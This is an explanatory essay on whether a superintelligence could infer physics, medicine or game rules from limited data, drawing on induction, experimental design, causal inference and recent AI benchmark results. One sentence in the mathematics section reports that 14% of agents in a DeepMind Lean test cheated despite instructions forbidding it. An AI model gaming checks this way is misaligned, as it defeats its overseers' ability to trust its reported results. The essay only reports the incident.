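### The case against the apple

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines Yudkowsky's claim. He takes it to mean that the superintelligence would think Newton's law of gravity highly likely after seeing three frames of the apple, and general relativity fairly likely after seeing one frame of the apple and one of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but titotal thinks a weaker claim would be of little interest, since a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without deducing them.

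He grants that the first few frames would reveal a lot. If the apple turned slightly, the shift in its markings might suggest a solid three-dimensional object, and a third frame could suggest that it was accelerating. After that, each frame adds less, and once twenty frames have shown steady acceleration, the next two thousand add almost nothing.

He also argues that the video would count against Newton's theory of gravity, because two apples falling side by side fall at the same rate and show no sign of pulling on each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. (His figure for the resulting acceleration is about ten times too small, which makes no difference to the argument.) To measure such a force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls,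 a delicate balance and a shelter from draughts.

Several theories simpler than Newton's fit the video. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10^25 times as heavy as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. The grass is no more helpful, because its shape depends on its density and stiffness, which the video doesn't show.

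At the end, titotal reveals that both his example pictures were computer graphics, made without using any law of gravity, Newton's or Einstein's.

### Replies from the comments

Several people who replied to titotal thought he had treated the superintelligence too much like a physics student. They argued that an ideal reasoner would use every clue in the picture. Shadows and the bending of light in water droplets contain information about optics, which leads to electromagnetism and then to relativity. The reasoner would also ask what kind of universe could contain apples, since stable matter depends on quantum physics. One commenter pointed out that an unseen planet is not such a strange idea if you assume the world continues beyond the edge of the picture. Another noted that an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three-dimensional space, because a force that spreads out evenly there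 weakens with the square of the distance.

Titotal responded to the argument from light by saying that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, which is much less information than a spectrum contains. At least one critic agreed that this made the problem much harder.

The main disagreement was about simplicity. At everyday speeds and distances, general relativity predicts almost exactly what Newton's law does, so the apple fits both theories. One commenter argued that Newton's theory only looks simpler because people learn it first. The equations of general relativity fit on one line, and they might seem the obvious choice to a mind thoroughly familiar with curved geometry. But titotal replied that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and fewer assumptions. He said anyone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory and would just give the apple a constant downward acceleration.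 The commenter objected that this confuses the shortest law with the one that is easiest to compute, since Solomonoff induction favors the shortest law regardless of running time.

By the end, titotal and his critic were closer than they had seemed. titotal agreed that general relativity could well count as the simpler theory, given Maxwell's equations and the evidence on the speed of light. His critic declined to defend the three-frame claim and said it might be an overstatement.

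Another commenter pointed out, in a reply that deserved more weight than it got, that AIXI needs "bridge rules" as well as the laws of physics to predict pixels. These rules specify, for example, that there is a camera pointing at an apple on a planet of a certain size. They take far more bits to state than the laws do, so the commenter guessed that AIXI would favor theories with more complicated laws and simpler bridge rules. Someone else thought the bridge rules might fit in about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video might be enough for AIXI, but nobody in the discussion had calculated either figure.

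### Listing, favouring and confirming

Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish between listing a theory as a possibility, favouring it over its rivals, and confirming it.

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. This is true of a reasoner that uses Solomonoff induction, but only because it starts with every computable theory before it sees any frames. A real superintelligence couldn't list every theory, so it would have to think of general relativity itself. Riemann developed the geometry that the theory uses decades before Einstein needed it, which suggests that a superintelligence could. Apples of different weights also fall at the same rate, which is a real hint, since it was one of the facts that led Einstein to his theory.

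*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that evidence can't support a theory that starts with zero probability. Suppose someone wants to know what fraction of ravens are black, and begins by treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that the fraction is exactly 1 is then zero, and it stays zero even after they see a million black ravens. If they instead reserve half of the starting probability for the theory that all ravens are black, seeing 100 black ravens raises its probability to about 99%.

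Whether a reasoner favours general relativity over Newton's theory after three frames depends only on how many bits it takes to state each theory. Both predict the same pixels, so neither these frames nor more video of the same kind would change their relative weights. If general relativity takes 100 more bits to state, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰ that of Newton's theory. If it takes ten fewer, its weight is about 1,000 times that of Newton's theory.

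Confirming general relativity requires an observation where its predictions differ noticeably from Newton's. Footage of a falling apple doesn't capture such a difference, so no analysis of the footage can confirm the theory.

### What Einstein already had

People who think data matter less than reasoning often cite Einstein, who did no experiments on gravity and relied on thought experiments. He was confident of general relativity before the test of 1919. One of titotal's critics thinks Yudkowsky's superintelligence differs from Einstein only in degree.

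But Einstein had a great deal of other people's data. Maxwell's equations summed up decades of laboratory work on electricity and magnetism, and careful experiments had detected no effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. In 1889 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös used a sensitive balance to show that gravity accelerates different materials equally, to about one part in 20 million.

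Astronomers had also tracked Mercury long enough to find a tiny error in Newton's predictions. The planet's oval orbit slowly turns, and it turned faster than predicted by about 43 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. (Titotal gives 38, the first estimate, from 1859.) In November 1915 Einstein found that his new theory accounted for the extra turning.

Philosophers disagree about how much a theory gains from explaining a fact its inventor already knew, since he might have designed it to fit. Hutter uses Mercury's orbit as his example and argues that the universal prior solves this problem, because a theory's starting weight depends on its length and not on when someone thought of it. Adding a special clause to fit a known fact makes the theory longer and so lowers its weight. General relativity needed no special clause for Mercury, so on this view the old measurements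 counted fully as evidence for it.

The eclipse tested a new prediction. In 1911 Einstein had calculated that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about 0.87 arcseconds at most, the same amount that Newton's theory gives. With his finished theory he doubled the figure to 1.75. In 1919 British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. Their best photographs from Brazil gave about 1.98 arcseconds, and those from the island of Príncipe gave about 1.61. A second telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, but its images were blurred and the team set that result aside.

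The eclipse was good evidence against bending of half the size general relativity predicts, but even taken at face value it supplied no more than a few dozen bits. If general relativity takes about 1,000 bits to state, an ideal reasoner starting from nothing would need roughly that much evidence to pick it out. Most of that evidence must have been available by 1915.

Einstein's success supports both sides to some extent. It shows that existing data can be enough to reveal a theory nobody has thought of, and a superintelligence might find more such cases in today's data. But Einstein's data came from balances, telescopes and laboratories that people had built to measure particular things, so his success gives no reason to think a video of an apple would have been enough.

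### Laws and particular facts

Some people defend a broader version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which a few minutes of almost any video would be enough to derive Newton's physics, and probably relativity and quantum physics too. They argue from simplicity. A program that simulates general relativity might take only a few thousand bits, and few other programs that short would fit the video.

This is plausible for everyday mechanics. A few minutes of video of objects rolling, swinging and colliding would show a great deal about motion, friction and light. Beyond that, the argument depends almost entirely on the prior, because simpler approximations fit the video just as well as the laws that leave visible traces in it. The evidence needed to tell them apart is often of a kind that a short video can't contain. For example, a few minutes of video couldn't show Mercury completing even one orbit of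 the Sun, which takes 88 days.

A real superintelligence wouldn't need to do any of this, because it could read a physics textbook. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* makes the stronger objection that a superintelligence which knows nothing about the world is mathematically impossible. On this account, intelligence consists largely of patterns learned earlier and reused, so a system has to work through a lot of data before it can learn quickly from a little.

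Someone who knew all the laws of physics would still not know many particular facts about the world, such as a person's genome. One commenter on titotal's essay says Yudkowsky puts the length of the laws at about 500 bits, and another commenter guesses less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth up to two bits. Physics allows an enormous number of other genomes, and which one a person has depends on billions of years of accidents.

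Suppose 1% of a city's million inhabitants have an infection, independently of each other. Each person's status then carries about 0.081 bits of information, so identifying everyone who is infected takes about 81,000 bits. A perfectly accurate yes-or-no test gives at most one bit, even on a mixture of samples from many people. Doctors would therefore need at least about 81,000 tests on average, however well they understood the biology. A drug designer faces a similar problem, because the laws of chemistry don't show which proteins a particular tumour cell is making today.

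In practice such facts are rarely independent, and a superintelligence could gain most by using the connections between them. Infections spread between people who meet, and related cells have similar contents, so a few measurements may reveal many other facts. Astronomers already work this way when they infer what a distant star is made of from its light, or find a planet from a slight, regular dimming of that light. But as one commenter observed, they still can't tell where the islands are on that planet, because the star's light contains almost no information about them.

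## Choosing experiments, and data that cannot settle a question

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 samples of drinking water, exactly one of which is contaminated. A technician who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests. But the technician could instead mix a little water from 500 of the samples and test the mixture, which shows which half contains the bad sample. Repeating this with the half that contains the bad sample narrows the search to 250 samples, then 125, and so on. Ten tests are enough to find it, because 2^10 is slightly more than 1,000.

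Ten tests are enough even if they all have to run at the same time. The technician numbers the samples from 0 to 999 and writes each number in ten binary digits. One mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, another contains every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results then give the ten digits of the bad sample's number.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2019), in *Group Testing*, trace pooled testing to the 1940s, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis and nearly every blood test came back negative. In 1943 Robert Dorfman suggested mixing blood from several men and testing them individually only if the mixture was positive. (In practice a large pool can dilute the signs of disease until the test misses them.)

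How much pooling saves depends on how rare the infection is. For the city of a million people with a 1% infection rate, the minimum was about 81,000 tests on average. Dorfman's scheme with groups of 11 would need about 196,000, by the formula in *Near-Optimal Pool Testing under Urgency Constraints* (2021). Better schemes get closer to the minimum. If half the city had the infection, each person's status would carry a full bit, and pooling would save nothing. Pooling is also impossible with the combination lock, because each try can rule out only one combination.

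### Expected information gain

Mixing 500 samples is the best first step because its result is the hardest to predict. To make this precise, let θ be the unknown fact, ξ the design of an experiment and y its result. Write H(θ) for the entropy of θ, which measures the reasoner's uncertainty in bits. The expected information gain of the design is

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, ξ)],

which is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it. The average covers every result the experiment might give, weighted by how likely the reasoner thinks it is. The statistician Dennis Lindley described this way of comparing experiments in 1956, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*.

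The technician starts with log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits of uncertainty. Testing a single sample gains about 0.011 bits on average, because the result will almost certainly be negative. Testing a mixture of 500 samples gains one bit on average, the most any yes-or-no test can.

For most real experiments, finding the best design takes a great deal of computation. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) explains that a program has to consider many possible results and, for each one, many possible explanations. With the standard simulation method, halving the typical error in the estimate of how much an experiment would reveal usually takes about eight times as much computation. Newer methods need less. The most computation is needed when each result has to guide the choice of the next experiment, though experimenters usually learn more that way than by fixing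 every step in advance. Faster and better reasoning directly reduces the number of observations needed, and a superintelligence could probably do much better than today's researchers, who often choose experiments by judgement.

But the calculation is only as reliable as the reasoner's model of the experiment. If two samples were bad instead of one, repeated halving would find one and miss the other. The ten simultaneous mixtures could even identify a clean sample as bad. Rainforth and colleagues accept that rules of thumb may work better than the formula when nobody can build an accurate model.

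### When information is worth having

An experiment can be informative and still not be worth doing. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after an observation instead of before it:

value = E[best expected payoff once y is known] − best expected payoff now.

Take a food company that must either ship a batch or throw it away. A clean batch earns $100,000, a contaminated one costs $200,000 in recalls, and throwing the batch away earns nothing. The company thinks there is a 20% chance of contamination. If it ships without testing, it can expect

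0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000.

Now suppose it can use a test that gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the batch is clean or not. It would ship only if the batch passed. The chance that the batch is clean and passes is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance that it is contaminated and passes is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The company can then expect

0.72 × $100,000 − 0.02 × $200,000 = $68,000.

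The test is therefore worth $28,000, and the company should use it if it costs less than that. A perfect test would be worth $40,000.

If the company had good reason to put the chance of contamination at 1%, the same test would be worth nothing, even though it would still provide about 0.025 bits of information. A batch that failed would still have only about an 8% chance of being contaminated, so the company would ship whatever the result. If a contaminated batch cost $2 million, however, the test would be worth $8,100 even at 1%.

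The two measures agree when the decision is which probabilities to state. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that if the payoff is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the truth, the value of an experiment equals its expected information gain.

Knowledge can therefore replace some experiments. A superintelligence that understood the company's machinery might be justified in estimating the risk at 1% when the company's managers could only estimate it at 20%, and it would then skip the test. It would still need some basis for the lower figure, and if that figure was wrong, the calculation would lead it to ship bad food.

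### How many patients a trial needs

Halving works well on water samples because each test gives a reliable answer. Patients are harder to learn from, since many recover or fall ill for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

Suppose 10% of patients with a heart condition have a heart attack within a year, and a new drug would reduce this to 8%. Researchers give the drug to one randomly chosen group, or arm, and a placebo to another. They usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each arm needs about

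n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where the 7.85 comes from those two standards.

| Rate without the drug | Rate with the drug | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | about 13,500 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 40% | 32% | about 560 |

Halving the difference between the arms roughly quadruples the number of patients, because the difference is squared in the formula.

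Better statistics can reduce these numbers, but only so far. Suppose a reasoner already knows the 10% rate exactly, so it doesn't need a placebo arm, and has narrowed the rate with the drug to either 10% or 8%. Each patient's outcome then provides about 0.0035 bits of evidence on average, because most patients have no heart attack at either rate. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes 4.3 bits, or roughly 1,200 patients, even for an unlimited reasoner with the same information about each patient.

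A better theory of the disease helps in other ways. It might lead to a stronger drug that cuts the rate to 5%. It might help doctors identify patients at higher risk, as in the last row of the table, where the drug still prevents a fifth of heart attacks but a trial needs far fewer people. Or it might lead to a more sensitive measure, such as a scan of the arteries, which could show an effect in every patient, not only in the few who have attacks. Showing that the scan predicts heart attacks would also take data.

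A new drug would still need a trial, because even a very good theory leaves some doubt about what the drug will do in people. Researchers could skip the trial only if no plausible result would change their decision.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

In 2022 Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argued in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that the main bottleneck in AI was shifting from learning from data to deciding what data to learn from. A fixed dataset leaves things out and goes out of date, and a simulator contains only what its designers put in. They concluded that to keep getting more general, a system must keep looking for new data outside both. They also noted that learning agents mostly train in simulation because exploring the real world is expensive and can be dangerous.

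Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved how serious the danger can be. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any computable world, it eventually does as well as anything could from its current position. Suppose an agent tried some course of action 50 times and then never again. In some computable world that has looked exactly like the real one so far, a 51st try would bring the highest possible reward forever. The agent would do badly in that world, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every course of action forever.

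If one of those things has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000. In the long run, it is certain either to destroy itself or to lose any real opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being incapacitated. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world gives close to the highest possible reward forever.

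Much research on learning agents avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any earlier situation. Under that assumption no mistake is permanent, so an agent designed around it may ignore permanent mistakes, which are the ones that matter most in the real world.

AIXI, which stops exploring once it is certain enough, isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example. One button always pays half a point. Another pays nothing until some unknown date and a full point from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. The agent values each later point at 0.9 times the one before. At the start it thinks there is a 25% chance that the second button already works, so trying it once is worth

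0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

on average, compared with 0.5 for the safe button. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the date will never come. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so it goes back to the safe button. It may be wrong, but the value of finding out is too low.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he would never be sure. A superintelligence with good judgement would presumably leave many such questions open, and the theorem doesn't apply to an agent willing to do that. But the agent may miss some useful discoveries as a result.

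Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, perhaps a human, choose what to do. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. In a small simulated world where mistakes could be permanent, it did better than both its mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. But it is only as safe as the mentor, and it may never discover a good strategy that the mentor would not have tried.

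### One set of records, two causal stories

Some questions stay open no matter how much data of one kind anyone collects. An answer is identified if enough data of a given kind would determine it. The panel with two switches taped together was a simple failure of identification.

Failures in medicine are harder to notice. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,200 patients. Of the 600 who took a certain drug, 360 (60%) recovered, compared with 240 (40%) of the 600 who didn't. The obvious explanation is that the drug helps.

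But suppose doctors mostly gave the drug to patients with mild illness, and nobody recorded how ill each patient was. The true figures might then be these:

| Illness | Took the drug | Of whom recovered | Didn't take it | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 500 | 350 (70%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Severe | 100 | 10 (10%) | 500 | 150 (30%) |
| All | 600 | 360 (60%) | 600 | 240 (40%) |

The bottom row matches the records exactly, but in it the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 20 points in both groups. If the drug helps, 60% would recover if everyone took it and 40% if no one did. If it harms, these figures are reversed. A billion more records of the same kind wouldn't show whether the drug helps or harms. Severity is a confounder, something that affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.

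The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers, which he calls seeing, doing and imagining. A question about seeing is "How often do people who take the drug recover?" A question about doing is "How many would recover if we gave it to everyone?" A question about imagining is "Would this patient, who took it and died, have lived without it?" In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost every possible system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random would have zero probability of being an exception. They add that neither more computation nor more data from the lower layer would help.

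The absence of a pattern can also mislead. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, half of patients recover whether or not they get a treatment, which suggests that the treatment does nothing. But the same data would appear if it could save a quarter of all patients and those patients happened never to receive it. In that case, giving it to everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

A randomised trial settles questions about doing. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the two arms will contain about the same number of mild cases, and a trial with about 95 patients per arm would usually show whether the drug in the table helps or harms. Even a perfect trial may not settle questions about imagining. If half the patients in each arm recover, the treatment may have no effect on anyone, or it may save the patients who would have died without it and kill those who would have recovered.

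Better records can sometimes settle the question. If the hospital had noted how ill each patient was, comparing equally ill patients would show that the drug does harm. This works only if severity is the sole confounder, which the records can't confirm. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that conclusions about interventions need assumptions beyond those needed to study patterns in data.

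Observations can contain far less information than is needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs systems in which a few bits describe everything an observer could see, but the number needed to describe the effects of interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. These are worst cases built for a proof, and real systems may be much easier. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) gives a practical example from electronic health records, which mix facts about patients' bodies with facts about how each hospital cares for them. Under the paper's assumptions, the records alone don't determine how the two combine to produce the outcome.

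### A sealed room with a large library

In the blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye concludes that a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected would still reach a limit, and could get past it only by leaving the room to intervene in the world.

That is true of some questions, but the theorem covers only what follows from passive observation alone, and the library in the room would also contain the results of many experiments. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem isn't a general barrier to causal inference, and much of their work is about drawing causal conclusions from observations combined with modest assumptions. They also note that in some sciences, such as molecular biology and Newtonian physics, researchers may know the mechanisms. Anyone who knows a mechanism can calculate what an intervention would do without carrying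 it out, just as engineers can work out that a bridge will collapse if they remove its supports.

A reasoner may not have to decide which causal model is true. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies when models that fit the same history also agree about an intervention's effect. If they agree about the intervention being considered, choosing between them would not improve the decision.

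Reasoning without new experiments can therefore achieve least where mechanisms are poorly understood, past experiments are few and plausible explanations imply different actions, as with many questions about new drugs. Raye also points out that better reasoning leads to better experiments, so a superintelligence that did need to run experiments might not need to spend long on them.

### Missing outcomes

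Even a randomised trial can have an identification problem, because some patients move away or stop answering the telephone. Suppose 1,000 patients received a treatment, and researchers know the outcome for 800 of them, including 480 successes. If the treatment failed in all 200 missing patients, the success rate is 48% (480 out of 1,000). If it succeeded in all of them, the rate is 68% (680 out of 1,000). The data show only that the rate is somewhere in this range.

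In general, if a share m of outcomes is missing and the success rate among the rest is s, the true rate lies between

s(1 − m) and s(1 − m) + m.

The width of the range is m, whatever the number of patients. A trial of 100,000 people with a fifth of the outcomes missing would leave a range 20 percentage points wide. A larger sample reduces only the random error in the two ends of the range.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, use problems like this to question the prospects for superintelligence. One extreme example they give is a US election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted answered, and 54.4% of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

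The same arithmetic applies to the hospital's drug, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under the treatment they didn't get. Half the 1,200 patients took the drug, so half the outcomes with the drug and half the outcomes without it are missing. The recovery rate if everyone took it lies between 30% and 80%, and the rate if no one did lies between 20% and 70%. The drug could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 40 percentage points or raise it by as much as 60, so the data are consistent with both stories.

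A range like this may not settle a decision. Suppose the new treatment's success rate lies between 48% and 68%, and an older treatment is known to succeed in 55% of patients. Someone who wants the best worst case will choose the older treatment, since 55% is better than the new treatment's possible 48%. Someone who wants to limit how far they could fall short of the better option will choose the new one, because it could be at most 7 points worse than the old, while the old could be 13 points worse. Dominitz and Manski say there is no consensus on which rule is right, and more computation wouldn't produce one.

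Dominitz and Manski argue that intelligence in such cases mainly means knowing which possibilities to take seriously, without assuming too much or ignoring what is known. They doubt that today's kind of AI will do this better than people. Machine-learning methods usually fill gaps by assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that the missing cases resemble the known ones. Dominitz and Manski found no published method that made a weaker assumption and reported a range of possible answers. They also worry that very large datasets will encourage people to believe the problem has gone away.

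They also reject Occam's razor, the rule that simpler theories are more likely to be true, because they know of no serious reason to believe it. This challenges AIXI and Solomonoff induction, whose priors depend on simplicity. In the hospital example, a prior that favours short descriptions would give more weight to the explanation in which the drug helps, since it needs no hidden severity. If that explanation were false, more records of the same kind would never correct the mistake.

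The bounds apply to any reasoner with only those data, even an unlimited one. The prediction about AI is a weaker claim, a judgement based on the methods researchers have published so far. A system that reasons about why patients drop out need not use the standard shortcut just because it appears in its training data. A superintelligence with wide medical knowledge might well find better assumptions than people do. Dominitz and Manski accept that some future form of AI could find an approach that no human can yet imagine, though they firmly believe the present path won't lead there.

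### What it costs to narrow the range

Researchers can narrow the range of 48% to 68% by making assumptions or by getting different data.

| What researchers add | Success rate | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% to 68% | The range may be too wide to guide a decision |
| The missing patients' rate is within 10 points of the known 60% | 58% to 62% | Someone has to justify the 10 points |
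| The missing patients resemble the known ones | 60% | The answer is wrong if patients left because the treatment was failing |
| The outcomes of all 200 missing patients | Exact | Staff have to find everyone |

The middle rows show what Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility, which is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable. All of the improvement in the second row comes from the 10-point assumption, though the narrow range looks almost as good as data. If the true rate among the missing patients was 20%, the overall rate is 52%, well outside that range.

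Following up a sample is often a good compromise. Suppose staff choose 50 of the 200 missing patients at random, find all of them, and learn that the treatment succeeded in 20. The estimate for all 1,000 patients becomes 56%, give or take about 3 points. This takes 50 difficult searches instead of 200 and replaces an assumption about the missing patients with a measurement. If staff can't find ten of the 50, a gap of about 4 points remains, which is smaller than the original gap.

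Some questions depend on data that nobody can go back and collect. The Earth's climate has only one history, and no one can rerun the last century with less carbon dioxide. Several climate models fit the record reasonably well but forecast different amounts of warming. Dominitz and Manski expect that any solution will need knowledge of how the climate system works. They don't think the simplest model is necessarily the most believable, or that feeding more data into an opaque program will settle the matter.

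## How AI systems perform when they must discover the rules

In most of the best-known successes in AI, people supplied complete rules and the system could check its own work as often as needed. A program that plays chess against itself, for example, can quickly determine whether a move was legal and who won, whereas a chemist has to run a reaction to find out whether it works. Researchers now also test systems that have to discover the rules by acting, and scores on one such test rose from almost zero to almost perfect in six months.

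### Problems with known rules

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. In 2017 it played about 44 million games against itself within hours, then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Its practice games followed the real rules exactly, so it could learn everything it needed from them. But it could never have learned from self-play that tired opponents make more mistakes, because its simulated opponents never got tired.

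A later DeepMind program, MuZero, matched AlphaZero at chess and Go without using the rules to plan its moves. Instead, it learned its own model of what each move would lead to. However, it had millions of practice games to learn from, and the game software gave it the legal moves at each turn and the final result. Not having the rules matters much less when a system can easily run many experiments.

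Mathematics offers similar advantages. The axioms are fixed, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof without contact with the outside world. AI has improved quickly in this field. In July 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

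The people who wrote those problems already knew the answers, so open problems are a harder test. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. An internal version of Astra found them, using computation that would cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an earlier model. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also turned each argument into a proof that Lean can check. Some mathematicians objected to OpenAI's approach, and Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* questions its academic rigour.

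In September OpenAI claimed that a newer internal model had solved the million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on it with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied the rumours about the proof's origins. He said the model had solved a related problem independently and by quite different means, though its solution to the full problem used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

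The Next Web argued that a mathematical claim isn't a result until someone can check it. It pointed to a DeepMind test in which 100 agents worked on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% of the agents cheated although their instructions forbade it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind the Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the formal definitions. People still have to check that those definitions match what mathematicians mean and that the result is new. These checks can take much longer. The claims about the exponential time hypothesis, announced later in October, were still unconfirmed in December.

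Even so, these results are good evidence that existing knowledge implies a great deal that nobody has yet worked out. They can't show how well a system would do when the only way to check an answer is to run an experiment.

### Learning a game by playing it

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored very low on a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games. The result puzzled OpenAI in July 2026 because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and beaten a Pokémon game.

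Those games make up ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. An AI player is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes a game, FT09, in which small patterned tiles show which of the surrounding tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Players have to work out this rule by clicking and watching what changes.

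According to the paper that introduced the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games rely only on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the notion that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers also checked that luck wouldn't be enough to win. A player choosing moves at random should win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on the easy opening levels.

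### Scoring actions against people

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, it ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and chose someone at or near the middle, such as the third of four or five. If that person took h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

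with a cap slightly above 100%. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for one fifteenth of the score and the last for a third.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so the AI can think for as long as it likes between moves without lowering its score. The score therefore roughly measures how many observations a system needs, which is unusual for an AI test.

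The Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a typical person. An agent that finished every level just inside that limit would score only about 4%. It is therefore hard to tell from a very low score whether an agent learned slowly or learned nothing.

### From half a percent to nearly all

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | How it kept track between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
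| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Its written replies |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | The official set-up, which discarded its reasoning |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | The official set-up |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Notes it chose to keep |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Saved reasoning and summaries |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The March figure comes from an April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original scores, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The first version of the paper compared the AI with the second-best of ten people. The revised version uses a slightly easier standard and ranks Opus 4.6 first.

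Astra's two September scores came from the same model playing the same games with different harnesses, the software that controls a model's memory and tools. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

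A player who works out a rule on move 20 but forgets it by move 30 must use more moves to find it again. A model's notes usually contain less information about the game than the full history does. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore seems to reflect limits on how much Astra could retain rather than on its ability to discover the rules.

An earlier result from OpenAI supports this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning, compared with its official 7.8%. (OpenAI calls the gain a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games.)

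Harnesses can also give unfair help. On a version of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using other games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. François Chollet, who designed the test, therefore rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. Astra's 99.9% meets that standard, although comparisons between models are less exact because companies' settings differ.

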